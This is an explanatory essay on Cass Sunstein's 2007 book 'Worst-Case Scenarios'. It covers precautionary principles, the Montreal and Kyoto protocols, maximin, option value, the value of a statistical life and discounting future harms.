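# Cass Sunstein's Worst-Case Scenarios (2007): law and policy for catastrophic risks

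## Why Sunstein wrote about worst cases, 2001 to 2007

*Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007), by the American legal scholar Cass R. Sunstein, is about what governments should do to prevent disasters that are unlikely but would be very large. Its main cases are terrorism and climate change, but it also covers ozone depletion, genetically modified food, hurricanes and avian flu. Sunstein was then a professor of law and political science at the University of Chicago. He had written a good deal on constitutional law before turning to how people and governments reason about risk. The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books in 2008, thought it was Sunstein's thirtieth.

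Sunstein was puzzled by how differently governments treated uncertain threats in the years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The United States went to war in Iraq over weapons that might exist, but declined to limit greenhouse gases without firmer proof of harm. France and Germany tended to take the opposite position on both questions. Sunstein examined this contrast in a series of articles from 2003 onwards, which the book brings together. In the 2009 paperback, the chapter "Of Terrorism and Climate Change" compares public reactions to the two threats, and "A Tale of Two Protocols" compares two environmental treaties. "Catastrophe" and "Irreversibility" develop two narrow precautionary principles of Sunstein's own. "Money" covers putting prices on lives and other losses, and "The Future" covers what people today owe to later generations.

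### Outcomes and odds

Cost-benefit analysis, which Sunstein defends with reservations, compares the total expected gains and losses of a policy, usually in money, before a government adopts it. The expected value of a policy is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. City Journal's review of *Worst-Case Scenarios* quotes an example from the book that compares a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths with a 50 per cent chance of 200. Both come to 100 expected deaths, so Sunstein holds that the first deserves no less attention than the second. The reviewer objected that 10,000 deaths at once would damage a society far more than this calculation reflects. Sunstein partly agrees, and his chapter on catastrophe starts from this point.

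The multiplication needs probabilities, which are not always available. Under *risk*, the outcomes have known probabilities. About 40,000 people a year were dying on American roads when the book appeared, and anyone could predict the next year's figure fairly closely. Under *Knightian uncertainty*, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. An intelligence officer in 2001 could describe a terrorist nuclear bomb in New York but had no past cases for working out the odds. Under *ignorance*, people cannot list all the outcomes. Manufacturers first used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators because the alternatives were flammable or toxic. The idea that CFCs might destroy the ozone layer dates only from a 1974 paper by Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, as Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*.

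### Panic and neglect

The book's subject is people's susceptibility to "excessive overreaction and utter neglect" when they face a worst case, as quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly's review. The example of overreaction is a rule attributed to Dick Cheney, the American vice-president. Waldron retells the story from Ron Suskind's book *The One Per Cent Doctrine* (2006). In November 2001 Cheney learned that a former chairman of Pakistan's atomic energy commission had met Osama bin Laden in Kandahar that August. Cheney's advisers began to discuss how likely it was that the man had offered help with a nuclear weapon. Cheney interrupted to say that if the chance was one per cent, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response".

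In terms of expected value, a 1 per cent chance of an attack that would do damage L justifies precautions costing up to L/100. The doctrine treats the attack as certain, and so justifies precautions costing up to L, a hundred times as much. Sunstein's main objection is that the response may itself do harm. A long war meant to prevent another 11 September may produce more terrorists. Closing the borders in case a cargo ship carries a bomb might kill thousands by deepening poverty abroad. And if an invasion has a 1 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, the doctrine treats that catastrophe as certain too, which implies that the government should both invade and not invade. These objections don't imply that a 1 per cent chance should be ignored, and Sunstein had written in 2003, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, that heavy spending against terrorism was worthwhile even at fairly low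 probabilities.

Sunstein explains the two reactions with two findings from psychology. *Terrorism and Probability Neglect* (2003) describes the first, probability neglect, in which people feeling strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and overlook how likely it is. He added that terrorists seem to understand this, since the fear they cause can far exceed the danger. The second is the availability heuristic, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman identified. People judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they can misjudge how likely it is.

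The evidence for availability is good, at least for individuals. Sunstein collected much of it in *The Availability Heuristic, Intuitive Cost-Benefit Analysis, and Climate Change* (2006). People buy more earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, then less as memories fade. In one experiment, students read that an invented illness, "Hyposcenia-B", was spreading on their campus. Some read that it caused symptoms that are easy to picture, such as muscle aches and severe headaches, while others read that it caused an inflamed liver and a malfunctioning nervous system. All the students imagined having the disease for three weeks, wrote a description, and rated their chance of catching it. Those given the easily pictured symptoms thought themselves much more likely to fall ill.

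In the United States, according to this explanation, everyone could recall the attacks of 2001, but no comparable event brought climate change to mind. Sunstein writes that before the attacks, voters would have rejected anything like the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that Congress easily passed within weeks of them. The harm from climate change comes slowly and mostly in the future. In a 2006 poll, Americans ranked the environment twelfth among the country's problems and climate change ninth among environmental problems, well below damage to the ozone layer. Sunstein thought it might take "a kind of September 11 for climate change" to alter this.

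This is plausible, but it extrapolates a long way, from students and insurance buyers to whole nations. Sunstein calls it a hypothesis that he cannot establish, because nobody had collected comprehensive data on how different countries perceive risks. He also notes that Europeans were willing to act even though they had no climate disaster to remember either. Availability therefore cannot fully explain the difference, so he adds a second factor, the public's rough weighing of costs and benefits. Americans expected limits on greenhouse gases to cost them a lot, and Europeans did not.

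### The case against the strong precautionary principle

Many environmental lawyers saw the precautionary principle as the answer to neglect. In its weak form, the principle holds that a lack of proof of harm is not a reason to refuse to regulate. The standard text is the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" does not excuse governments from taking cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. The UN climate treaty of the same year has nearly the same wording. In its strong form, the principle requires restrictions on an activity until someone shows it to be safe. The usual texts for the strong form, which are not treaties, include the World Charter for Nature and the Wingspread Declaration. The Charter, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, states that if "potential adverse effects are not fully understood, the activities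 should not proceed". The Wingspread Declaration, issued by a meeting of scientists, officials and activists in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity.

Sunstein does not object to the weak form of the precautionary principle, but he argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that the strong form "leads in no direction at all". The strong form forbids any activity that might do harm until it is proved safe, and nearly every activity might do some harm. A ban or a regulation might also harm health or the environment, and nobody has proved it safe, so the principle forbids that too. It also forbids doing nothing, because inaction has its own dangers.

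The argument depends on substitute risks, which are dangers that a precaution against another danger creates or increases. In the simplest case, drug approval, letting a drug reach patients too early can harm them, as happened with thalidomide, a sedative of the 1950s and 1960s that caused severe birth defects. But while regulators test a new drug, people die of the disease it might have treated. A harder case is DDT, a pesticide that rich countries banned to protect birds and people. In some poor countries it was among the best means of killing the mosquitoes that carry malaria, so a ban there could cause many deaths.

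Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance, and that many people think it does because they overlook some of the risks involved. People dislike losses more than they value equal gains, so they give more weight to a new drug's side effects than to the cures it would bring. They tend to see nature as benign and technology as the source of danger. They also focus on one problem and miss a regulation's effects elsewhere.

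Logically, this argument defeats only a principle that applies to everything at once, and it is hard to find a regulator who uses one. Even the sentence in the World Charter covers only activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature, whose proponents should show that the benefits outweigh the damage. The treaty establishing the European Community said that environmental policy "shall be based on the precautionary principle" without defining it. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines call for proportionate measures and an examination of the costs and benefits of both action and inaction. The global treaty on persistent pollutants, agreed in 2001, restricts DDT but lets countries spray it against malaria, an exception that accounts for the risk a full ban would create.

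Drug licensing comes close to the strong form of the precautionary principle, since a manufacturer may not sell a drug until it has shown that the drug is safe and works. Yet people don't find the rule paralysing, as it covers one class of products and specifies who must prove what. A critic can still object that delay kills more people than caution saves, and Sunstein's point about substitute risks is a good reason to check. But the answer depends on the numbers, which differ from rule to rule. Sunstein himself cites a collection of case studies in which governments acted too slowly, including on asbestos and sulphur dioxide.

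The numbers used to estimate a substitute risk can also be misleading, so that risk needs as much evidence as the original one. Waldron points to an article in which Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule applied the same reasoning to the death penalty. Some studies had found that each execution deters 18 murders, and if that is right, abolition also leads to deaths. In 2012 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that such studies provide no useful evidence for or against deterrence.

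### The American worst-case rule

For a few years, American law required officials to describe worst cases in writing. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. In the late 1970s, the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees the Act, added a rule for missing information. An agency had to disclose what it didn't know and obtain any missing facts that mattered to the decision. If it could not obtain them, or could do so only at exorbitant cost, it had to prepare a "worst case analysis", weigh the need for the project against the danger, and indicate how probable the worst case was.

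In 1983 an appeals court applied the rule requiring worst-case analysis, holding that the environmental study for an oil port in Galveston Bay had to consider a supertanker losing its entire cargo. The Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the requirement in 1986, saying it drew agencies into endless speculation. Under the replacement, agencies still had to discuss catastrophic effects of low probability, but only where credible scientific evidence supported the analysis. That condition is workable under risk but much less so under Knightian uncertainty, where the evidence is thin by definition. In 1989 the Supreme Court held that the National Environmental Policy Act itself does not require worst-case analysis. In 2025 the Council rescinded all its regulations under the Act, including the 1986 rule, and left agencies to their own procedures.

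### Montreal and Kyoto

Sunstein's largest case study concerns two treaties. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut CFCs by half, and later to phase them out. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, most rich countries agreed to limit greenhouse gases. The United States led the first effort and refused to ratify the second. Yet the problems look alike. Both involve long-lived gases from many countries, and in both most of the harm falls on later generations. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein traces the difference to what each treaty promised the United States, in billions of dollars:

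| | Montreal, all parties comply | Montreal, US acts alone | Kyoto, all parties comply | Kyoto, US acts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits to the US | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs to the US | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates from the time, in 1985 dollars. They rest on a projection that skin cancer would kill more than five million Americans by 2165, and that a 50 per cent cut in CFCs would reduce those deaths to about 200,000. Sunstein compiled the Kyoto figures, in 1990 dollars, from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. Kyoto's benefits are small because the treaty would have reduced warming by only 0.03 °C by 2100. It set no limits for China or India, could not affect past emissions, and required rich countries to cut their emissions only slightly below 1990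 levels.

On these numbers the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had followed. Sunstein uses this to explain much of the difference in how countries treated ozone and climate. In 1987, under a Republican president not known for environmental protection, the Senate voted 80 to 2 to press for strong action on ozone. Ten years later, under a Democrat, it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. American firms came to support the Montreal Protocol once they had made progress on substitutes for CFCs, while Britain, which had a large CFC exporter to protect, held back. At Kyoto the positions were reversed, and some of the promises required little. Russia promised to stay at its 1990 level when its emissions had already fallen to 70 per cent of that level. Sunstein says much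 the same of Germany, but less convincingly, because his own table lists a German target of 21 per cent below 1990 and shows that Germany had not reached it by 2003.

Sunstein presents the figures as what influential analysts believed when the decisions were made, not as the truth about climate change or a justification of the American position. (Waldron and others objected that a purely American calculation leaves out what the country owes to those it harms.) He also acknowledges that the two choices alone don't show that the United States acted out of self-interest. On the same estimates, the Montreal Protocol was a bargain for the whole world and Kyoto a net loss for it, so a perfectly altruistic United States would have chosen the same way. He replies that the Council of Economic Advisers study that settled the argument inside the Reagan administration counted only domestic effects. This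 is decent evidence for Montreal, but for Kyoto he has little beyond the Senate's stated reasons.

Daniel Magraw, an environmental lawyer, replied when a law review reprinted the article that the comparison underestimates how much wider the climate problem is, both in the activities that cause it and in the measures needed to address it (Magraw 2008). His point is fair, but it helps explain Kyoto's high cost more than it contradicts Sunstein's account.

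The weak point in the table is the $12 billion estimate of the benefit. Nordhaus and Boyer's cost estimates run from $91 billion, with worldwide trading of emission permits, to $852 billion with none. Even the lowest is several times the benefit, so the verdict on Kyoto depends on the benefit estimate. A lower discount rate, which reduces the value of future gains by less, would raise that estimate considerably, and the analysts of the Montreal Protocol had used a fairly low rate. The possibility of catastrophe also matters. Nordhaus and Boyer put the economic effect on the United States of a gradual warming of 2.5 °C close to zero, leaving out catastrophic outcomes, but they put the American loss from catastrophic climate change at 22.1 per cent of GDP.

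## The book's rules for catastrophic and irreversible harm

The climate estimates leave open how much a government should spend to prevent a very large loss that will probably never happen. In the chapter "Catastrophe", Sunstein proposes a Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle, under which governments give special attention to risks with extremely bad worst cases, even unlikely ones. The chapter "Irreversibility" adds an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which governments pay extra to keep the option of preventing a permanent loss while they learn more. Sunstein had already argued for both principles in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) and covered the catastrophic one alone in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006).

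Both articles base the catastrophic principle on the same three observations. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a truly enormous loss. Politicians delay precautions that cost money now and pay off only in the distant future. And for some dangers, nobody can assign probabilities. The first two are reasons to do an ordinary cost-benefit analysis and act on it. Only the third calls for a different method, so the principle has versions of quite different strength.

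### Small chances of enormous losses

The mildest version asks officials to do the multiplication and take the answer seriously. Take, as an illustration, a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths. The expected loss is 200 deaths, the same as if 200 people were certain to die. At $6 million for each expected death avoided, a typical value of a statistical life at the time, removing the risk justifies spending

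0.000001 × 200,000,000 × $6 million = $1.2 billion.

Someone who neglects the risk because it is so unlikely would spend nothing, while someone who treats it as a certainty, as Cheney's rule treats a 1 per cent chance, would spend up to $1,200 trillion, roughly twenty times the world's annual output at the time.

The sum is only as accurate as the probability estimate. If the true chance is one in 100,000, the justified spending is $12 billion. If the chance is one in ten million, the justified spending is $120 million. Few people could tell these chances apart for an event that has never happened. Still, even a rough estimate is enough to rule out both neglecting the risk and spending $1,200 trillion on it.

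### A premium for disasters

Very large disasters also do damage that a death count doesn't measure. The deaths of 200 million Americans, about two-thirds of the population in 2006, would wreck the economy and the government on which the survivors depended. The book calls this kind of effect the social amplification of a large single loss. A stronger version of the catastrophic principle therefore adds a premium to the expected value, much as householders pay more for fire insurance than the average loss from fires.

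The premium is limited because it has to correspond to some further damage. If, for example, the collapse after the disaster added half as much harm as the deaths themselves, the justified spending would rise from $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion. A precaution costing $50 billion would still be unjustified.

The size of the premium is hard to choose. Nobody has records of a modern society losing most of its people in a single disaster, so any figure, whether a half or ten times, is a guess. The premium can also conflict with Sunstein's account of fear. Part of the damage from a terrorist attack comes from the public's reaction, which he regards as often excessive. If that reaction counts towards the premium, a government will spend more on whichever dangers frighten people most. This is defensible, since panic does real harm, but it counts some of the overreaction he criticises as a cost.

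### The dispute over maximin

Under Knightian uncertainty, officials can list the possible outcomes but have no probabilities for them, so they cannot calculate an expected value. One rule for this situation is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The strongest version of the catastrophic principle allows governments to follow maximin in this situation if one of the possible outcomes is catastrophic. Global warming is Sunstein's main example.

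The economist John Harsanyi thought maximin absurd. In a 1975 paper he imagined a New Yorker choosing between a dull, badly paid job at home and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job means flying there, and the plane might crash. Under maximin, the New Yorker must take the dull job, however small the chance of a crash. Sunstein replies that this is a case of risk, because airlines and insurers know roughly how often planes crash. The New Yorker can therefore work out that the flight is worth taking, and Sunstein argues that nobody should use maximin where such figures exist.

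That answer is right about the example, but the example has a further problem. People also die in accidents in New York, so the worst outcome is death in either city, and maximin does not favour either job. The same can happen under real uncertainty. If a new technology might cause a catastrophe, and doing without it might cause another just as bad, maximin gives no more guidance than the strong precautionary principle.

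John Rawls, the political philosopher who made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), recommended it only when three conditions hold: the people choosing have no reliable probabilities, they care little about gains above the minimum that maximin secures, and the other options include outcomes they could hardly accept. In *A Core Precautionary Principle*, Gardiner (2006) built a precautionary principle from these conditions and added that the outcomes must be realistic possibilities, so that policy isn't based on far-fetched disasters. He held that this narrow principle matches most people's intuitions about central cases of precaution, including the main environmental ones.

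*There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that claim. It argues that a handful of separate precautionary practices, like those in navigation, together match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank such practices from weak to strong. A navigator who keeps clear of a reef and one who slows down in fog are both being careful, but neither is applying a milder form of the other's rule. This is a fair criticism of the idea that precaution has a single essence, but it is a weaker objection to Sunstein, who proposes separate principles for separate problems.

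Another objection is that the conditions make maximin trivial, since people hardly need a rule against taking a chance when they could lose everything and have almost nothing to gain. This objection would succeed if governments always recognised such cases, but Sunstein's account of neglect gives reasons to think they don't. The more serious problem is that the condition about gains rarely holds. Cutting greenhouse gases, for example, means giving up things people care about a good deal.

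Economists also object that maximin implies infinite risk aversion, because a person who follows it will give up any gain, however large, to make the worst outcome slightly less bad. Sunstein replies that risk aversion describes how people respond to known probabilities, and under Knightian uncertainty the probabilities are unknown. He is correct as a matter of definition, but maximin still leads to the behaviour that worries the economists. If one option brings either 10 or −5 and another brings either 15,000 or −6, an official following maximin takes the first, which is not sensible even when the probabilities are unknown.

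Milton Friedman denied that Knightian uncertainty exists. In his view, we can treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event, since their willingness to bet reveals the numbers. The social theorist Jon Elster made a good point in response. A political scientist could, if pressed, name a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would think of acting on it. The book also considers a milder objection, that Knightian uncertainty is real but rare, because regulators can usually estimate at least a range of probabilities. This is harder to dismiss, because most regulation deals with risks whose probabilities are neither firmly known nor completely unknown.

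The reasons for giving worst cases special attention may not depend on this argument. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes aversion to unknown probabilities from giving bad outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known. It concludes that the second is the better foundation for the precautionary principle, and it describes versions that give the worst case more attention but not all of it. On this view, a government could pay extra to guard against catastrophe without first settling whether Friedman was right.

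Sunstein's position is less strict than maximin. He asks how much worse the worst case is under one option than under the other, and what a government loses by avoiding it. In his example, one option brings either 10 or −5, and another brings either 15 or −6. Maximin requires an official to take the first. Sunstein thinks this would be a mistake, because it gives up a possible extra gain of 5 to avoid a possible extra loss of 1. Arithmetic supports him, since if the same event decides the outcome under both options, the first has the higher expected value only when the chance of the bad outcome is above five in six.

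If the −6 in this illustration were −600, the cautious option would have the higher expected value whenever the chance of the bad outcome was above one in 120. An official who could not name a probability might still be unable to rule out a chance that high, and would then have good reason to avoid the −600. Sunstein's test works well here, but only by reintroducing a rough judgement of probability. Officials who had no idea of the odds could only compare the sizes of the losses, and he gives no figure for how large the difference must be.

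### What counts as irreversible

Treaties and statutes often single out irreversible harm without defining it. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. Someone who spends an afternoon playing tennis instead of working can't get that time back, so a useful definition of irreversible harm has to be narrower.

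In ordinary speech, a harm is irreversible if restoring what was there before is impossible or extremely difficult. This is a matter of degree, since even a felled forest can grow back at some cost over enough time. Irreversibility in this sense does not justify special precautions by itself. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, for example, but nobody proposes a principle to prevent it. Irreversibility is part of how serious a harm is, and the permanence of death is one reason deaths from air pollution are worse than illnesses. A principle based on this kind of irreversibility would therefore add little to the principle for catastrophes.

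Sunstein argues in the same paper that this leaves something out. People who mourn an extinct species mean that the loss is large, but also that the species was unlike anything else and that neither money nor another species could replace it. He accepts this, and thinks it explains concern about extinction better than any economic idea does. But he adds that while it should affect how officials think about a loss, they can't derive a particular policy from it or use it to decide how much to spend on preventing the loss.

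Economists use "irreversible" more narrowly, to describe an investment when the investor cannot get the money back. Advertising is the standard example, while a bond is reversible because the owner can sell it. An investor who makes an irreversible investment gives up the chance to wait for better information, and that chance has value. Sunstein bases the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle on this idea.

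### Paying to keep a choice open

Option value is the value of keeping a choice open while information improves. An investor may buy land with gold under it even though mining would lose money now, because the owner can mine later if costs fall. Sunstein finds the same logic in American environmental law. The National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to describe "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of resources" in a project, and courts have insisted that agencies complete this study before making the commitment. The study takes time and money, but it lets officials learn about a permanent loss while they can still avoid it.

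The economic argument comes from *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* by Arrow and Fisher (1974). They imagined a choice between preserving a redwood forest for recreation and opening it to clear-cut logging. Logging would in effect destroy the forest for good, and the authorities did not yet know what preservation would be worth. Arrow and Fisher showed that the expected benefits of logging should be reduced to reflect the options it removes.

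To see where the reduction comes from, suppose clearing a forest is worth 16. Keeping it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 30, with equal chance, and the authorities will learn which in a few years.

| | If keeping proves worth 0 | If keeping proves worth 30 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Keep for good | 0 | 30 | 15 |
| Wait, then decide | 16 (clear) | 30 (keep) | 23 |

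If the authorities had to decide once and for all, they would clear the forest, since 16 is more than 15. If they wait, they can clear it if it proves worthless and keep it if it proves valuable, which is worth 23 on average. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 7, the difference between 23 and 16. This gain comes entirely from being able to act on the new information, which the authorities could not do if they had already felled the trees. It does not depend on any dislike of risk.

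The 7 is also the most the authorities should pay for the delay. If a few years without timber would cost them 8, they should clear the forest at once. Under Sunstein's principle, people should also pay only a limited amount to avoid an irreversible loss, depending on how uncertain the loss is and how much they are likely to learn.

The source of the information also matters. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, pointed out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. This is reasonable for a forest whose value depends on future tastes or on research done elsewhere, but less so for a new crop or drug, because people learn much about it by using it. If the authorities in the illustration learned nothing by waiting, the best they could expect afterwards would still be 16, and the 7 would disappear.

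### Irreversible losses on both sides

Richard Posner, a federal judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, applied the idea of options to climate change in a 2004 book on catastrophes. Greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere so long that their build-up is practically irreversible, and even steady or slowly falling emissions raise the concentration. Posner argued that modest emissions cuts now are like buying an option to slow or stop warming later at a lower cost. The saving might come from the smaller build-up, or from new technology that the cuts encourage.

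The range of forecasts gives this argument some support. In 2007 the UN's climate panel projected warming of between 1.8 and 4.0 °C by 2100, and 4 °C would do far more damage than 1.8 °C. If a government learns in thirty years that the world is heading for 4 °C, it will benefit from the emissions cuts it has already made.

Sunstein agrees with much of this but says Posner considers only one of the irreversible losses. Cutting emissions requires power stations and equipment, and if warming turns out to be mild, nobody can recover the money spent on them. The cuts may also lead countries to rely more on nuclear power, as its defenders in China had urged, and that might do permanent harm of its own. The OECD notes in its treatment of cost-benefit analysis that both the benefits and the costs of a policy can be irreversible, with fishing fleets as a familiar example of equipment that has no other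 use. Fisher himself wrote that, in the abstract, it is unclear whether uncertainty about the climate is a reason to invest sooner or to wait. Some economists have concluded that it favours waiting.

Another example shows that either acting now or waiting can be the better choice. Suppose that cutting emissions has an unrecoverable cost of 10, and that climate damage without the cuts will be either 0 or 30, with equal probability. Cutting now prevents an expected 15 of damage, for a net gain of 5. If a government can wait to learn how large the damage will be and still prevent all of it, it will spend the 10 only when it needs to, and the expected gain rises to 10. But if half of the 30 becomes unavoidable in the meantime, the expected gain from waiting is only 2.5, and the government should cut now. The two choices are equal when a third of the damage becomes unavoidable.

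So the dispute depends on how much people lose by waiting, which is an empirical question. In 2000 Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that postponing emissions cuts by ten years would cost very little, which supports delay. By 2008 Sunstein considered "wait and learn" increasingly implausible for climate change, and judged that the irreversible losses from warming justified the irreversible costs of larger cuts. He based that judgment on estimates of the losses. The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle alone could not have supported it, because the principle applies to the sunk costs of the cuts as well as to the warming.

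## How the book prices lives and the future, and what reviewers said

To compare the cost of a precaution with the deaths it prevents, officials need to put a price on those deaths. The $6 million used earlier is a typical price, called the value of a statistical life. Sunstein defends such prices in the chapter "Money" and explains the reasoning in more detail in articles he published in 2007.

### The value of a statistical life

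Most of the evidence comes from the labour market, where dangerous jobs tend to pay more than similar safe ones. Sunstein and Rowell (2007), in *On Discounting Regulatory Benefits*, give the standard calculation. Suppose workers want an extra $600 to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Among 10,000 such workers one death is expected, and together they receive

$600 × 10,000 = $6 million.

The $6 million figure describes what people accept for risks of about this size. No worker has agreed to die for that amount, so Sunstein and Rowell consider the phrase "value of a statistical life" highly misleading.

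Where no market exists, researchers ask people directly what they would pay. In *Willingness To Pay vs. Welfare* (2007), Sunstein asked about 35 Harvard Law School students what they would pay for a rule on arsenic in drinking water that would cut their yearly cancer risk from one in 500,000 to one in 600,000. The median answer was $50 a year. Sunstein treats this as a reduction of one in 100,000, which gives a value of $5 million per life, close to the official figures. But the difference between the two risks is one in 3 million, so the median answer implies $150 million. The students probably had little sense of how small the change was, which is a problem for any survey about tiny risks. Sunstein also asked the same number of students what they would want for accepting the opposite change, and the median answer doubled to $100.

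### The case for willingness to pay, and its limits

Willingness to pay is the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a risk. The book's main argument for using it is that people already decide how much to spend on their own safety, and "those judgments should be respected". The article on welfare illustrates this with an imaginary city, Paretoville, where everyone has the same income, knows the facts and pays in full for any protection. If the residents would pay at most $50 to remove a risk, a rule that costs each of them $80 makes them worse off by their own judgment. This holds even if they are all poor, because they have more urgent uses for the money and making them buy expensive safety doesn't make them richer.

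The people who benefit from a regulation sometimes pay for it. When a government removes carcinogens from drinking water, customers pay through their water bills. After workers' compensation laws came in, the wages of non-union workers fell by almost exactly the expected value of the new benefits.

Sunstein admits that the argument fails when other people pay most of the cost. Suppose a water rule costs $50 a person, and its beneficiaries would be willing to pay $20 for it but are charged only $5. The water companies' owners and employees pay the other $45. The rule fails a cost-benefit test, since $50 is more than $20. Yet if the beneficiaries are poor and the others rich, the beneficiaries' $15 gain may do more good than the others' $45 loss does harm. Sunstein thinks something similar may have happened in California, where buyers of new cars paid between $1,000 and $2,000 for pollution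 controls and the poorest neighbourhoods saw the largest improvements in air quality. In 1980 people in wealthier areas breathed 25 per cent less nitrogen dioxide than people in poorer ones, and by 1998 the gap had almost gone.

People also misjudge what will benefit them. One of Sunstein's invented characters would pay $1 million for a holiday home in Aspen that she would never use. Another, who is poor, won't pay $600 for health insurance that would greatly improve her life. Officials who can spot such mistakes have a reason to depart from willingness to pay, though Sunstein warns that they often can't spot them.

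On this account, willingness to pay matters only as evidence of people's welfare, and Sunstein has kept to that view. In a later article on the value of a statistical life, he advised regulators to follow cost-benefit analysis in general and to adjust for welfare or distribution only in compelling cases. In *Willingness To Pay* (2025), he again defended the measure as imperfect but apparently the best available and the easiest to administer.

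### Discounting a death a century away

The chapter "The Future" takes up discounting, which gives future costs and benefits less weight than present ones, at a fixed yearly rate. At a rate *r*, a benefit worth *V* in *t* years has a present value of *V*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. If avoiding one death is worth $8 million, avoiding a death 100 years from now is worth the following today:

| Yearly discount rate | Present value |
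|---|---|
| 0% | $8,000,000 |
| 3% | $416,000 |
| 5% | $60,800 |
| 7% | $9,200 |
| 10% | $581 |

White House guidance at the time advised agencies to use discount rates of both 3 and 7 per cent, so the same death could count for 45 times as much at the lower rate as at the higher. In practice, according to Sunstein and Rowell, the Environmental Protection Agency used 10 per cent for locomotive emissions, 7 per cent for drinking water and 3 per cent for lead paint, with no apparent reason for the differences.

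The lawyer Lisa Heinzerling and the economist Frank Ackerman objected that at a 5 per cent discount rate, a billion deaths in 500 years matter less than one death today. Sunstein and Rowell reply that officials are discounting money, not lives. The $8 million is what people would spend on reducing risk, and money due in twenty years is worth less than the same amount now because people can invest what they have now.

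This is a good answer for people who are already alive. If arsenic might give someone cancer in twenty years, officials can find out what that person would pay today to avoid the risk, and that amount already includes any discount they apply. Officials can also estimate what people will pay in future and discount it, but they must first allow for rising incomes. If the value of a statistical life grew by 2 per cent a year, $8 million would become $58 million in a century. At a 5 per cent discount rate, that is worth about $441,000 today, seven times the figure in the table.

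Surveys give no clear guidance on the right discount rate. In one that Sunstein and Rowell cite, people thought saving one life today was as good as saving 45 lives a hundred years from now, which implies a rate of nearly 4 per cent. In another, most people thought a death from pollution would be equally bad next year or in a hundred years, which implies a rate of zero. Even a consistent answer would show only the preferences of people now living, who are not the ones at risk.

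### What the present owes the future

Sunstein and Rowell accept that discounting can lead to injustice between generations. In their example, the 100,000 residents of Presentville each gain $60 from a polluting activity, $6 million in all. A century later the town has become Futureville, with a million residents, and the pollution exposes each of them to a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, so about 100 will die. Without discounting, their deaths count as an $800 million loss and the pollution should stop. At 7 per cent, the higher of the two official discount rates, the loss shrinks to about $922,000 and the pollution may continue. (The article gives $58,100, which is the figure for 10 per cent, but the conclusion is the same.) At 3 per cent, the lower official rate, the loss is $41.6 million and the pollution should stop. The result changes at almost exactly 5 per cent.

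Discounting would be fair to Futureville if Presentville invested the $922,000 and handed over the proceeds, which would reach $800 million in a century at 7 per cent. But Presentville may spend the money instead. Sunstein and Rowell see the same problem in climate change, since nobody is planning a fund for its future victims, many of them poor people in India and Africa. The economist Thomas Schelling compared cutting emissions to giving foreign aid. Sunstein and Rowell reply that a generation that plants a bomb to explode in two centuries is harming people, not just failing to help them.

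Even so, they reject a discount rate of zero. If saving a life counts the same in any year, while costs shrink with delay, then delay always looks better. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a $1 million programme costs the equivalent of $952,000 if it starts next year instead of today, and it saves just as many people. The same reasoning would justify postponing it every year, for ever. The argument holds only if waiting doesn't reduce the number of people saved or raise the cost, and the legal scholar Richard Revesz pointed out that many environmental problems get worse with neglect.

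They also argue that later generations benefit from economic growth, which a zero discount rate might hold back. The book makes a similar point in a passage that Cafe Hayek's *Sunstein nails it* (2007) quotes with approval. Since the future will probably be much richer, Sunstein writes, it makes no sense for the "relatively impoverished present" to transfer resources to it. The blog post adds that parents willingly make such transfers all the time. Later generations' greater wealth is a good reason not to subsidise them but a much weaker reason to harm them. Sunstein and Rowell doubt that it is acceptable for a poor community to cause 100 deaths in a rich one to gain $6 million.

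Sunstein and Rowell would keep discounting and decide separately what the present generation owes later ones. The book calls its standard for that obligation the Principle of Intergenerational Neutrality. They explain it with John Rawls's device of having people choose rules without knowing which generation they belong to. In the version that aims at welfare, everyone's interests count equally, whenever they live. Sunstein and Rowell leave open whether the goal is the highest average welfare or the highest total, which matters a great deal if policy affects how many people are born.

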